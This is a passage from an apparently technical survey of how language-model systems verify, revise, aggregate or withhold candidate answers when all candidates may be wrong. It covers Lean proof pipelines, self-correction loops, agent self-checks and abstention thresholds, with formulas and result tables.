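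Gathering more evidence about the candidates has the same limit. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about medical images. Its system checks individual claims, such as which part of the body an image shows, instead of scoring whole answers. Confirming a claim raises every candidate that asserts it and lowers every one that denies it, so one check can re-rank the whole set.

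This improved some selections, but the set of candidates stayed fixed. The sixteen samples included a correct answer for 61.5% to 82.1% of questions, depending on the dataset. For the other questions, evidence against all sixteen would only have changed which wrong answer the system returned, because the system returns the top candidate after its checks.

### Proof checkers and the statements they check

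Formal proof checkers are the limiting case. If Lean never accepts a wrong proof, f is zero, a equals s, and the precision ceiling is 100%. The formula reduces to

S = 1 − (1 − τp)^N

False rejections now only slow the system down, because it can keep sampling until Lean accepts a correct proof. If every candidate is wrong, Lean rejects them all.

But a person or program first has to translate the original question into a Lean statement. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how this translation can fail in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*. One model proposes answers to a problem, a second translates the problem into a Lean statement with a blank for the answer, and a third tries to prove the statement for the proposed answers.

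In one example, 12 candies are shared so that each child gets 4, and the problem is to find the number of children, which is 3. The translation left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean correctly accepted proofs for 3 and 6, since both divide 12, and rejected 5. If the only candidates had been 5 and 6, the system would have returned 6 with a valid formal proof.

The example also suggests a test. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two, the translation must be wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, this test flagged 1.8% of problems from mathematics competitions and similar sources. With three open-weight translators, it flagged 6.1% of the statements across all the experiments. The true error rates are probably higher, because a mistranslated statement may have only one provable answer, or the prover may miss the second.

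A model reviewing the translations would have missed some of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash each reviewed the 225 flagged statements, and both labeled 17 of them faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two different answers, both changed their verdict on all 17.

Lin and colleagues also tested sets with no correct answer by giving a small prover eight wrong candidates for every problem and not letting it suggest others. Lean accepted a wrong candidate for 6.6% of the statements. When the set included the correct answer, Lean accepted a candidate for 33.9%. These statements came from the open-weight translators, so a better translator would probably let fewer wrong answers through. The result still shows that a pipeline can have a substantial false positive rate even when its proof checker has none.

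Wrong reasoning may be especially hard to translate faithfully. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated steps of students' proofs into Lean, and experts judged the translations unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps and about 18% of the incorrect ones. A common cause was a small slip that made the step meaningless in Lean, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. The statement didn't compile, so the system revised it until it did, and in doing so corrected the student's mistake. A checker could then approve a step the student didn't write.

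Translation errors can also make a statement too easy or impossible to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the translation doesn't require the set to be non-empty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. If it replaces "there is an x such that for every y" with "for every y there is an x", the statement becomes trivial, because x can be y itself. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found both kinds of error in a widely used benchmark of formal problems, including 16 statements that nobody could prove as written.

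Even a faithful statement can have a proof that doesn't answer the question. A prover asked for all real x with x² = 4 can fill the blank with "the set of all x such that x² = 4". Lean accepts the proof because the resulting statement is true. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues let their prover propose new answers only when all the candidates are integers or decimals.

A rejection from such a pipeline is much weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the prover may have failed to find a proof. With candidates from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, Lean accepted the correct answer for 40.5% of the problems within eight attempts, while a majority vote over the same candidates was right for 52.9%, so many correct answers evidently went unproved. Lin and colleagues therefore return the majority answer whenever Lean has accepted nothing, which raises accuracy to 59.8%. But on a third of the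 problems, all eight of the small model's answers were wrong, and if Lean accepts none of them, the fallback still returns one.

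## What happens when a model revises or combines wrong answers

A selector can only return an answer that is already in its set. A model that revises a candidate, or that reads several candidates and writes a new answer (*aggregation*), can produce a correct answer even when every candidate is wrong. In practice, both methods succeed only some of the time, and a model that reads wrong candidates can be less likely to find the right answer than one that starts from scratch.

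### A revision loop with four rates

A revision loop alternates between checking and rewriting until the verifier accepts the answer or the rounds run out. The true positive rate τ and the false positive rate f describe its verifier, as in one-shot selection, and two further rates describe its rewrites:

- The *repair rate*, r, is the chance that rewriting a rejected wrong answer makes it right.
- The *damage rate*, b, is the chance that rewriting a rejected right answer makes it wrong.

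Let W be the chance that the loop ends with a right answer when the current answer is wrong, and R the same chance when the current answer is right. A wrong answer can end right only if the verifier rejects it, which has probability 1 − f. The rewrite is then right with probability r. Otherwise it is still wrong, and the loop is back where it started:

W = (1 − f) × (rR + (1 − r)W)

If the current answer is right, the verifier accepts it with probability τ and the loop ends. Otherwise the model rewrites it and may break it:

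R = τ + (1 − τ) × (bW + (1 − b)R)

Solving the first equation for W gives W = qR, where

q = r(1 − f) / (f + r(1 − f))

This q is the chance that the model repairs the answer before the verifier accepts a wrong version. Putting qR in place of W in the second equation gives

R = τ / (τ + b(1 − τ)(1 − q))

If r = 0.1, τ = 0.9, b = 0.5 and f = 0.2, then q = 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, R is 0.96, and W is 0.27. The table adds other values of f and r, and shows what happens if the system stops after three rewrites, which allows four checks. All the rows start from a wrong answer.

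| f | r | Ends right, no limit | Ends wrong, no limit | Right answer accepted within four checks | Wrong answer accepted within four checks | Nothing accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 27% | 73% | 17% | 52% | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 64% | 36% | 23% | 16% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 15% | 85% | 3% | 18% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The loop ends with a correct answer if a revision repairs the answer before the verifier accepts a wrong one. The odds of this are r(1 − f) to f, where r is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer and f is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. If r falls by a factor of ten, f has to fall by about the same factor to keep those odds. When r is zero, the loop can't end with a correct answer, and each further round gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong one. When f is zero and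 r is not, a loop with no limit on rounds eventually ends with a correct answer, as does sampling against a perfect proof checker.

If the model ignores its old answer and attempts the question from scratch, r equals the solve rate p, b equals 1 − p, and the loop is equivalent to drawing fresh samples until the verifier accepts one. Revision therefore beats resampling only if seeing the old answer and the criticism makes the next attempt better than a fresh one. An experiment that compares the revised answer only with the first answer can't show that revision beats resampling, because a fresh second attempt would also have raised the score.

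### Models that check their own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) ran such a loop in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, with GPT-4 as both generator and verifier, for up to 15 rounds. They used four kinds of puzzle whose solutions a program can check, with 100 puzzles of each kind. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with disguised names.

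| Puzzle | Single answer | Loop, GPT-4 checks | Loop, program checks | 15 fresh attempts, program checks | Right answers GPT-4 accepts (τ) | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepts (f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

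Self-checking made results worse on three of the four puzzles, while a program that checked correctly improved results on all four. The worst losses came from rejecting right answers. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted few wrong answers, but it rejected 96% of the right ones and then rewrote them. With GPT-4's τ and f, and r and b from the worked example, a loop without a limit would keep a right first answer only 18% of the time. A verifier like this also rejects most successful repairs, so a low f does little good by itself.

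In the "program checks" loop, the program's only feedback to GPT-4 was that its answer was wrong. Fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well, and 25 of them did better than the loop on every puzzle. Most of the gain therefore came from having more attempts and a reliable verifier. The exception was Blocksworld, where success rose to 87% when the program identified the first faulty move, compared with 72% for 25 fresh attempts, so specific criticism can help more than another attempt.

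Models newer than GPT-4 have made the same kind of mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The models wrote their reasoning as separate steps. If a model judged its answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and resumed from the step before it. On average, this corrected 6.2% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 10.9% of the right ones wrong.

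Those percentages have different denominators, so "breaks more than it fixes" is true of the rates but not always of the number of answers. If fewer than about 36% of a model's initial answers are right, the same rates produce more repairs than breakages. When every sample for a question is wrong, there are no right answers to break, so only the 6.2% repair rate applies.

Asking the model to check each answer nine times moved both rates in the same direction. If a single negative verdict was enough to trigger a rewrite, the loop fixed 8.1% of wrong answers and broke 21.4% of right ones. If all nine verdicts had to be negative, it fixed 3.5% and broke 6.0%. The way the loop ended was more informative:

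| How the loop ended | Right first answers broken | Wrong first answers fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model accepted the current answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model judged the answer wrong but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The rounds ran out | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return the first answer whenever the loop ended in either of the last two ways, which made the loop's average effect positive. But when the first answer is wrong, this safeguard discards the few repairs from those two outcomes and returns an answer the model had judged wrong.

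The models did much better when an outside check told them truthfully which answers were wrong. Under that condition, correction raised accuracy by 20–40%. The result also depended on how much of the old reasoning the model kept. Continuing from a point before the first error succeeded two to four times as often as continuing from a point after it. (Three other language models located the first error, and all three agreed in only about half of the cases, so the comparison is approximate.)

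### Where self-correction works without outside help

Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, and on these a model may be a good enough verifier of its own work. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one only requires reading through the clauses.

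In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models each answered, reread their answer and revised it once. On SAT, Mistral Large went from 35% correct to 65%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%. Mistral Large fixed about half of its wrong answers and the other four models fixed more than half, while none changed more than about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. This is good evidence that models can sometimes correct themselves without outside feedback.

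Accuracy also rose for all five models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the gain was statistically significant for only two. Here, however, DeepSeek V3.1 corrected 17% of its wrong answers and changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20% because it began with more than six wrong answers for every right one.

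When nearly every first answer is wrong, changing answers freely raises the score even if the model can't tell which ones are wrong. This is easier still with multiple-choice questions because, as Stechly and colleagues point out, anyone can solve a question with n options in n guesses by never repeating a rejected one. This gain is real, but it doesn't show that the model found its errors. Stav and colleagues didn't include a second fresh attempt as a control, so the size of the gain is unknown.

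### Rejecting an answer without helping to repair it

A verifier can reach the right verdict and still give useless feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) includes several critiques by Qwen3-8B that begin with the verdict "incorrect" and end by endorsing the error. In one example, the task was to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The correct answer is 48, but the candidate solution gave 54. The critique first marked 54 as wrong, then gave the correct count as 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and ended by marking the candidate's answer as correct.

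In the four-rate model, the verifier has rejected a wrong answer, so f is low, but its feedback gives the generator no basis for changing anything, so r is probably low too. The loop continues until the verifier accepts a rewrite. Wu and Raghunathan found that verification scores from an untrained verifier kept rising over the rounds while accuracy stayed flat.

Their remedy relies on the observation that a model finds an error more easily when it can see a correct solution. They showed Qwen3-8B the reference solution and had it criticise wrong attempts, then trained a copy of the model to write similar criticism without the reference. They tested the result on two sets of competition problems, a "Hardest" set where Qwen3-8B had failed all 32 of its earlier attempts and a "Hard" set where it had succeeded in fewer than 20%.

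After 20 rounds with the trained verifier, the loop solved 5.5% of the Hardest problems and 27.4% of the Hard ones. With the untrained verifier, it solved about half as many of the Hardest problems and 20.6% of the Hard ones. Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, solved 2.7% and 17.8% in a single attempt. On science questions chosen in the same way, success on the hardest group rose from 1.5% without verification to 21% with it. These are some of the clearest cases of revision reaching a correct answer when every candidate was wrong, although the loop still failed on more than 90% of the hardest math problems.

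In a further experiment, Wu and Raghunathan isolated the effect of criticism by making every verdict correct and varying only the text that came with it. The untrained verifier's criticism added 5.2 percentage points on the Hard problems compared with a bare statement that the solution appeared to be wrong, and the trained verifier's added another 3.2. Criticism therefore helped here, unlike in most of the GPT-4 puzzles.

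They also compared revision with drawing fresh samples using the same amount of compute. Revision worked better for the original generator and for one trained inside the loop, but worse for a generator trained only to get its first answer right, apparently because that model had never learned to use feedback. The better choice therefore depends on the generator's training as well as on the verifier.

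Even the trained verifier could contradict itself. In one of the printed problems, about a watch that loses time, it marked the solution's elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect, then calculated the correct time as 5 days and 20 hours, which is 140 hours.

### A study of 393 wrong answers

Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, built a loop that checks a solution claim by claim. The system lists the main claims, along with any requirement to find *all* the answers, and tests them in order, running Python where a calculation is needed. It stops at the first failed claim, describes the error, and has the model redo the solution from that point. It allows three rounds.

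Four models each answered 170 competition problems, and 393 of the 680 first answers were wrong. The new system corrected 38.7% of these, compared with 17.3% for Self-Refine and 10.2% for Self-Reflection, two earlier methods that rely on the model's own written criticism. It also made only 5 of the 287 initially right answers wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

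| How the process ended | Answers | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first answer passed its check | 354 | 267 | 87 |
| A rewrite passed a later check | 238 | 149 | 89 |
| The last check failed and the rounds ran out | 88 | 18 | 70 |

More than 70% of the system's final wrong answers (176 of 246) had passed its check. Answers that passed only after a rewrite were wrong more often (37%) than those that passed on the first check (25%). With fresh sampling, too, answers accepted later are less reliable than those accepted earlier.

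The table also gives estimates of the rates in the loop model. The first check accepted 87 of the 393 wrong answers, so f was about 22%. It accepted 267 of the 287 right answers, so τ was about 93%. About half of the 306 wrong answers it rejected ended up right.

Most repairs came in the first round. Average accuracy was 42.2% at the start, 60.4% after one round, 62.7% after two and 63.8% after three. The model with a constant r therefore overestimates the repairs in later rounds. Answers that are still wrong after the first rewrite come mostly from the harder questions, which are also the ones most likely to remain unsolved after ten samples.

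One of the wrong answers that passed shows how a careful check can fail. The problem asks for every remainder that the whole-number part of n!/((n + 1)(n + 2)) can leave on division by 32. There are 16, but Qwen 35B's first solution listed seven. The system computed the remainders for n from 1 to 50, found four more, and sent the solution back. In the next round it computed the same range, found the same 11 remainders that the revised answer listed, and approved it. The next value, n = 51, leaves a remainder that was not on the list. The revision and the second check both assumed, without proof, that the first 50 values produce every possible remainder.

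In some of the successes, the check itself largely solved the problem. One problem asks how many ways there are to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours multiply to more than 20. A DeepSeek model answered 28. The system tested this by having Python list every valid arrangement, which gave the correct answer, 56. Repair is much easier when a program can find the solution. In a later test, turning off the mathematical tools lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 67.1%.

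The methods had unequal budgets. On one of the DeepSeek models, the new system used about 89,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with 36,000 for Self-Refine. With a limit of 40,000 extra tokens, Self-Refine led by 59.4% to 54.7%. With 90,000, the new system led by 65.9% to 61.8%, and with 700,000, by 74.1% to 62.4%. Zou and colleagues did not test the same claim-by-claim verifier at choosing among fresh attempts, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from revising the old solution.

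### Agents that trust their own tests

Software agents usually check their work by running something, which should make their verdicts more reliable than a model's assessment of its own essay. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. For each run, they used language models to find when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that point, and ran the official tests on it. They could then compare the agent's own verdict with the test results.

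The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of the runs. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.7% of the time, but when it reported no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. The checks caught 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the right ones. These figures imply that only about three in ten first solutions were correct, which is why so many of the solutions that passed were wrong.

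The agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected. Multiplying the average detection and repair rates gives a wrong first solution about a 30% chance of being detected and then repaired. Checking was still well worth doing, since accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. On these averages, agents that stopped at their first complete solution would have lost nearly half of their successes.

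The repair rate ranged from 24% to 76% across agents, and its correlation with final accuracy was 0.98. Part of that correlation is automatic, because every successful repair raises final accuracy. More capable agents are also probably better at both solving and repairing.

Training can make a model better at repairing wrong answers. Luo and colleagues had a small model write a first solution and a stronger model, GLM-5.2, check and repair it. They then trained the small model on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. This raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 46.4% to 63.3%, while training on complete runs by GLM-5.2 raised it only to 55.1%. The first method probably works better because a model has to learn to repair its own kinds of mistakes, and GLM-5.2's complete runs contain different ones.

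### Reading wrong candidates or solving afresh

In aggregation, the model reads several candidate solutions at once. If it reads four wrong solutions and then writes the right answer, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it combined sound steps from different solutions or ignored them all and solved the problem itself.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, added the missing control, a copy of the model that was given only the problem. Another copy, with the same settings and reply-length limit, received the problem and four candidate solutions. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the problems were the 60 from the 2025 AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions. Farmanfarmaian built 472 sets of four candidates from the model's own samples and sorted the sets by how many candidates were correct.

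| Correct candidates in the set | Reads the four candidates | Solves afresh | Vote among the candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Aggregation produced some right answers that no candidate contained (15.5%), but the middle column shows that the same model produced nearly twice as many when it never saw the candidates. The 15.5% therefore doesn't prove that aggregation can recover from an all-wrong set.

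When two or more candidates are correct, the order reverses, and the model does much better by reading them than by starting again. A simple vote scored 96.0% in those cases, compared with 88.7% for aggregation, and required no further work by the model, although the difference could be chance. Aggregation looks most useful when exactly one candidate is correct, because a vote usually misses it. Its advantage over a fresh solution in that case was large on average but too inconsistent across problems to pass the statistical test.

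The obvious explanation for the first row is that the model copies the candidates. On the AIME problems, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one of them. The fresh solver hadn't seen the candidates, but 37.1% of its wrong answers still matched one, since a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the candidates' stated final answers with other wrong values, the model gave those values about 7 percentage points more often. However, hiding the final answers didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because many of them also appeared in the working.

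Copying is unlikely to explain all of the drop in accuracy, because unrelated solutions did similar harm. In a second run, the model solved 29.1% of problems afresh, 17.3% after reading the wrong candidates, and 12.7% after reading solutions to other problems. The model may have treated the task as reviewing and done much less reasoning of its own, since its replies averaged about 1,700 tokens after it read candidates, compared with 8,300 when it solved the problem afresh. Farmanfarmaian leaves the cause open.

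In a constructed test, the model was able to combine information from wrong candidates. The answer was the sum of two numbers, and two wrong candidates each contained a different one. The model found the sum 76.7% of the time with the candidates and never without them. Wrong solutions to a real problem may not contain the missing pieces, or the pieces may be harder to spot.

### How far the fresh-solve result reaches

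The loss in the first row came from problems that the model can sometimes solve. On AIME problems where at least one of 24 earlier samples was correct, the model scored 33.3% after reading wrong candidates and 52.8% when it started fresh. On similar HMMT problems, the figures were 7.7% and 36.5%. Where all 24 samples had been wrong, both methods scored 10% or less. A fresh attempt therefore helps when the candidates are all wrong through bad luck, but neither method helps much when the question is beyond the model's ability.

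The 27.7% probably also overstates how well a fresh attempt would do on the all-wrong sets that occur in practice. Farmanfarmaian could build an all-wrong set for any problem with enough wrong samples, and weighted every problem equally. Sets that arise naturally come much more often from hard problems, where a fifth attempt would usually fail too.

The evidence is also thin. It comes from one small model and 55 problems where every candidate was wrong, and the two methods differed in average accuracy on only about 20 of these. The main result was only narrowly significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0236 against a threshold of 0.025. It held when Farmanfarmaian generated new replies and scored the last answer in each instead of the first, but the problems were the same. The gap widened to about 16 points in that test. The candidates stopped at their first answer, so any later self-correction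 was missing.

Larger sets didn't reverse the result. On the AIME problems, the model did worse after reading the candidates than on a fresh attempt, by 17 percentage points with two wrong candidates, 13 with four and 19 with eight. A version of the model trained for longer reasoning solved so many problems that only three had all-wrong sets, which is too few to say whether stronger models have the same weakness.

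### Trained and recursive aggregators

Farmanfarmaian's model had no training in aggregation, and other researchers report gains from models that have it. According to Farmanfarmaian's comparison of the literature, two trained systems from 2025, GSR and SSA, beat methods that only select a candidate. In the GSR experiments, a model that was prompted but not trained to combine its samples did no better on average than a majority vote, so the training seems to matter.

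These gains can occur despite harm on all-wrong sets, because an average over all questions mixes the three rows of the table. Suppose 30% of the sets contain no correct candidate, 15% contain one and 55% contain two or more. At the rates in the table, the aggregator would be right on 64% of questions, a fresh attempt on 48% and a vote on 55%. The aggregator would be the most accurate overall, even though a fresh attempt is the better choice for every all-wrong set.

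Similarly, the error analysis for SSA showed that most of the correct answers it returned were already among the candidates. SSA sometimes seemed to produce a correct answer from an all-wrong set, but the researchers attributed most of these cases to formatting problems that had kept the scoring program from recognizing a correct candidate. Much of what a trained aggregator learns may therefore be how to select better among the candidates.

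Recursive self-aggregation (RSA) has given the best evidence for real combination. It keeps a pool of 16 solutions, has the model combine them four at a time into new ones, and repeats this for ten steps. With the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same two competitions, RSA reached 73.2% on AIME, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote with an equal generation budget and 43.9% for a single answer. On HMMT it reached 47.6%, compared with 35.0% for the majority vote and 27.2% for a single answer.

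In one RSA example, the task was to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1, which are 1, 21 and 81, giving 103. The final solution combined correct steps from several imperfect attempts into an argument that none of them contained. This is a single case, but it shows that recombination can happen outside a constructed test.

The comparison with voting controls for the number of attempts, since the vote used fresh samples, but it doesn't show what happened when every candidate was wrong. If only one sample has the correct answer, a vote loses it, whereas an aggregator often finds it, as in the second row of Farmanfarmaian's table. Over ten steps, a single correct solution could spread through the pool. RSA's whole advantage could come from this, without RSA ever turning a pool of wrong answers into a right one.

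## When a system should withhold its answer

When every candidate is wrong and revision doesn't fix any of them, the best a system can do is return nothing. But it can't detect this with certainty, and any rule that withholds wrong answers will also withhold some right ones. How strict the rule should be depends on how likely the answer is to be right and what each outcome is worth to the user.

### The break-even probability

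Suppose a right answer gains the user c, a wrong answer costs d, and no answer is worth zero. If the answer is right with probability P, returning it is worth on average

Pc − (1 − P)d

This is positive when P(c + d) is greater than d, so the system should answer only if

P > d / (c + d)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this rule to Chow, who published it in 1970. With 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, as in Kim and Jung's experiment, the threshold is 1/5, so even an answer that is probably wrong can be worth giving. With 1 point for a right answer and −9 for a wrong one, the threshold is 9/10. The rule also gives the 43% break-even point for the programmer's drafts, with c = 40 minutes saved and d = 30 minutes wasted.

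Abstaining may have its own value, e, which changes the threshold to (d + e) / (c + d). If a human expert takes over whenever the system abstains, e is positive and the system should abstain more often. For a chess player who has to move, having no suggestion is at least as bad as having a poor one, so e is −d or lower. The threshold is then zero or below, and the system should always answer.

If a system picks at random among the candidates its verifier accepts, the chance P that the returned answer is right equals the precision ceiling, however many samples the system draws. In terms of the solve rate p and the verifier's true and false positive rates, τ and f, Chow's rule becomes

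(p / (1 − p)) × (τ / f) > d / c

With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, an accepted answer is worth returning under the +4/−1 scoring if the solve rate is above about 1.4%. Under +1/−9, the solve rate has to be above one third. If the solve rate is zero, every accepted answer is wrong, so returning one always loses points.

To apply the rule, a system needs to estimate the solve rate for the question at hand. A benchmark average is a poor substitute because it includes questions the model can never solve. Penalties for wrong answers don't provide this estimate either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer +0.15 and a wrong one −0.85, which sets the threshold at 0.85, but notes that this scoring only gives the model an incentive and doesn't ensure that it knows its chance of success.

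### Why the threshold must rise with the number of candidates

Many systems abstain when the best score is below a fixed threshold. When every candidate is wrong, this rule fails more often as the number of candidates grows. If a threshold stops 95% of wrong answers and their scores are independent, at least one of 32 wrong candidates will pass 81% of the time. To keep that risk at 5%, the threshold has to stop 99.84% of wrong answers, since 0.9984^32 is about 0.95. If the scores of wrong answers follow a normal distribution, the operator has to raise the threshold from 1.64 to 2.95 standard deviations above their mean.

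### Letting annotators reject every answer

A threshold also needs scores with a meaningful zero point, which ordinary comparisons between answers don't establish. Rho and Lee obtain one by giving annotators an *outside option*, which lets them reject all the responses instead of picking the best one.

Rho and Lee model these choices with a method from economics. Each option has a reward plus some random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. The reward for rejecting everything can differ from question to question. Subtracting it from the rewards of all the responses gives rejection a score of exactly zero, and the probability that the annotator picks response i out of J is then

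e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J))

The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the term for rejecting every response. Rho and Lee call a response acceptable if its score is above zero, which means that an annotator shown only that response would accept it more often than reject it.

Suppose two responses score −1 and −2. The model predicts that the annotator rejects both 67% of the time, picks the first 24% and the second 9%. If both scores rise by 3, to 2 and 1, the chance of rejection falls to 9%. An ordinary softmax would give the two responses 73% and 27% in both cases.

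The zero point is correct only if the training data contain rejections in their natural proportion. If a developer discarded half of the "reject all" choices to balance the dataset, every score would rise by log 2, or about 0.69. A response that annotators accept one time in three would then score zero, putting it on the border of acceptability. Some developers discard all such choices. For example, the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its developers removed those cases before training.

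With several candidates, the threshold has to be above zero. Rho and Lee collect the scores of responses to hard prompts, let F(x) be the share of these scores that are x or less, and choose the threshold τ_N (unrelated to the true positive rate τ) so that F(τ_N)^N = F(0). The best of N responses to a hard prompt is then as unlikely to pass as a single response is to score above zero. Solving for the threshold, and never letting it fall below zero, gives

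τ_N = max(F⁻¹(F(0)^(1/N)), 0)

Here F⁻¹(u) is the score that a share u of the responses do not exceed. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

To find hard prompts for calibration, the procedure draws 150 responses to each prompt and tests whether fewer than 5% of all such responses would score above zero. At the chosen significance level, a prompt qualifies if at most one of the 150 does. The weakness of this test is that it relies on the reward model's own scores to determine which responses are acceptable. If the model wrongly scores several bad responses to a prompt above zero, the prompt doesn't count as hard, so the calibration leaves out the prompts most likely to fool the system.

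### What the outside option achieved

Rho and Lee tested the method on a toy task. A language model with only 270 million parameters continued the openings of film reviews, and a continuation was acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier judged it positive. The same classifier, with random noise added, stood in for the human annotators. (The text gives 1,000 test prompts, but the published counts add up to 2,000, so the rates below assume 2,000.)

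With one candidate per prompt, 104 responses scored above zero but were unacceptable. With 32 candidates, these false acceptances rose to 210, or about one prompt in ten, even though the average quality of the chosen responses improved. Rho and Lee's system drew 16 responses and returned the best one if it beat the threshold for 16 responses. Otherwise, it drew 16 more and applied the threshold for 32. This reduced false acceptances to 63.

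It also withheld 548 acceptable responses, compared with 74 for a fixed cut-off at zero. The last three columns of the table show the total points each policy would earn under three scoring rules.

| Policy | Acceptable, returned | Unacceptable, returned | Acceptable, withheld | Points at +4/−1 | Points at +1/−1 | Points at +1/−9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always return the best of 32 | 1,613 | 387 | 0 | 6,065 | 1,226 | −1,870 |
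| Return it if it scores above zero | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 5,946 | 1,329 | −351 |
| Raise the threshold with N | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 4,149 | 990 | 486 |

Each policy is best under one of the three rules. Compared with the cut-off at zero, the rising threshold avoids 147 unacceptable responses but gives up 486 acceptable ones. It is therefore worth using only if an unacceptable response does more than 3.3 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good.

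The experiment shows that the method works when acceptability is easy to recognise. A small reward model can learn to detect a positive tone, but that is little evidence that it could detect a flawed proof. Human annotators can accept a convincing wrong answer. A reward model trained on their choices would then score that answer above zero, and the outside option would not stop the system from returning it.

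### Preferring a refusal when the evidence is missing

An alternative is to train the reward model to prefer a written refusal when refusing is the right response. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about criminal law in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They gave four language models 100 questions, each with several sets of ten passages. Half of the sets lacked the passage with the answer, and for those sets any refusal ranked above any attempt to answer. Training on these pairs of refusals and attempted answers, together with pairs comparing the quality of answers, raised accuracy on their benchmark by up to 25.6 percentage points.

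Responses are often scored by summing the log-probabilities of their words, which favours short responses, and refusals tend to be short. A reward model can therefore appear to favour caution when it only favours short responses. Franzone and colleagues added training examples balanced for length and divided each score by the length of the response.

The rule for the other half of the sets is less helpful when every candidate is wrong. If the passage with the answer is present, the training data rank any attempt above a refusal, even if the attempt is wrong. That makes sense for discouraging lazy refusals, but it also teaches the reward model to prefer the least-wrong answer when the language model had the evidence and misread it.

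### What strictness costs

In Iyengar's software example, filtering a single patch per issue through a verifier lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. His planning method uses a small labelled sample to choose the verifier's threshold. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. A wrongly rejected patch matters less when the system has others to choose from.

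These success rates count a wrong patch the same as no patch. Submitting everything meant submitting wrong patches for 67.5% of the issues. If the filter had stopped half of those, it would have prevented about 34 wrong patches per 100 issues while also blocking 7.4 right ones. That would be worthwhile if a wrong patch does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. A maintainer who has to review each patch by hand might well prefer the filter.

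Strict checking of mathematical proofs can also exclude valid ones. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a verifier that accepts a proof only if it can write out a justification for every step. Sun tested it on 21 proofs that experts had already judged, most of them answers to the FirstProof problems. An ordinary check of the whole proof caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. The strict verifier caught all 10, but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones.

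One of those three proofs didn't state that a certain kind of group is linear, because experts in that area of mathematics take it for granted. The verifier didn't make that assumption, so it rejected the proof. Sun's system marks a step as flawed only if it finds a specific error and otherwise leaves the step open, so its output could show whether it found a mistake or just couldn't complete the check. A mathematician would treat those two rejections very differently. The sample is small, though. A verifier that accepts a quarter of all invalid proofs would still reject ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

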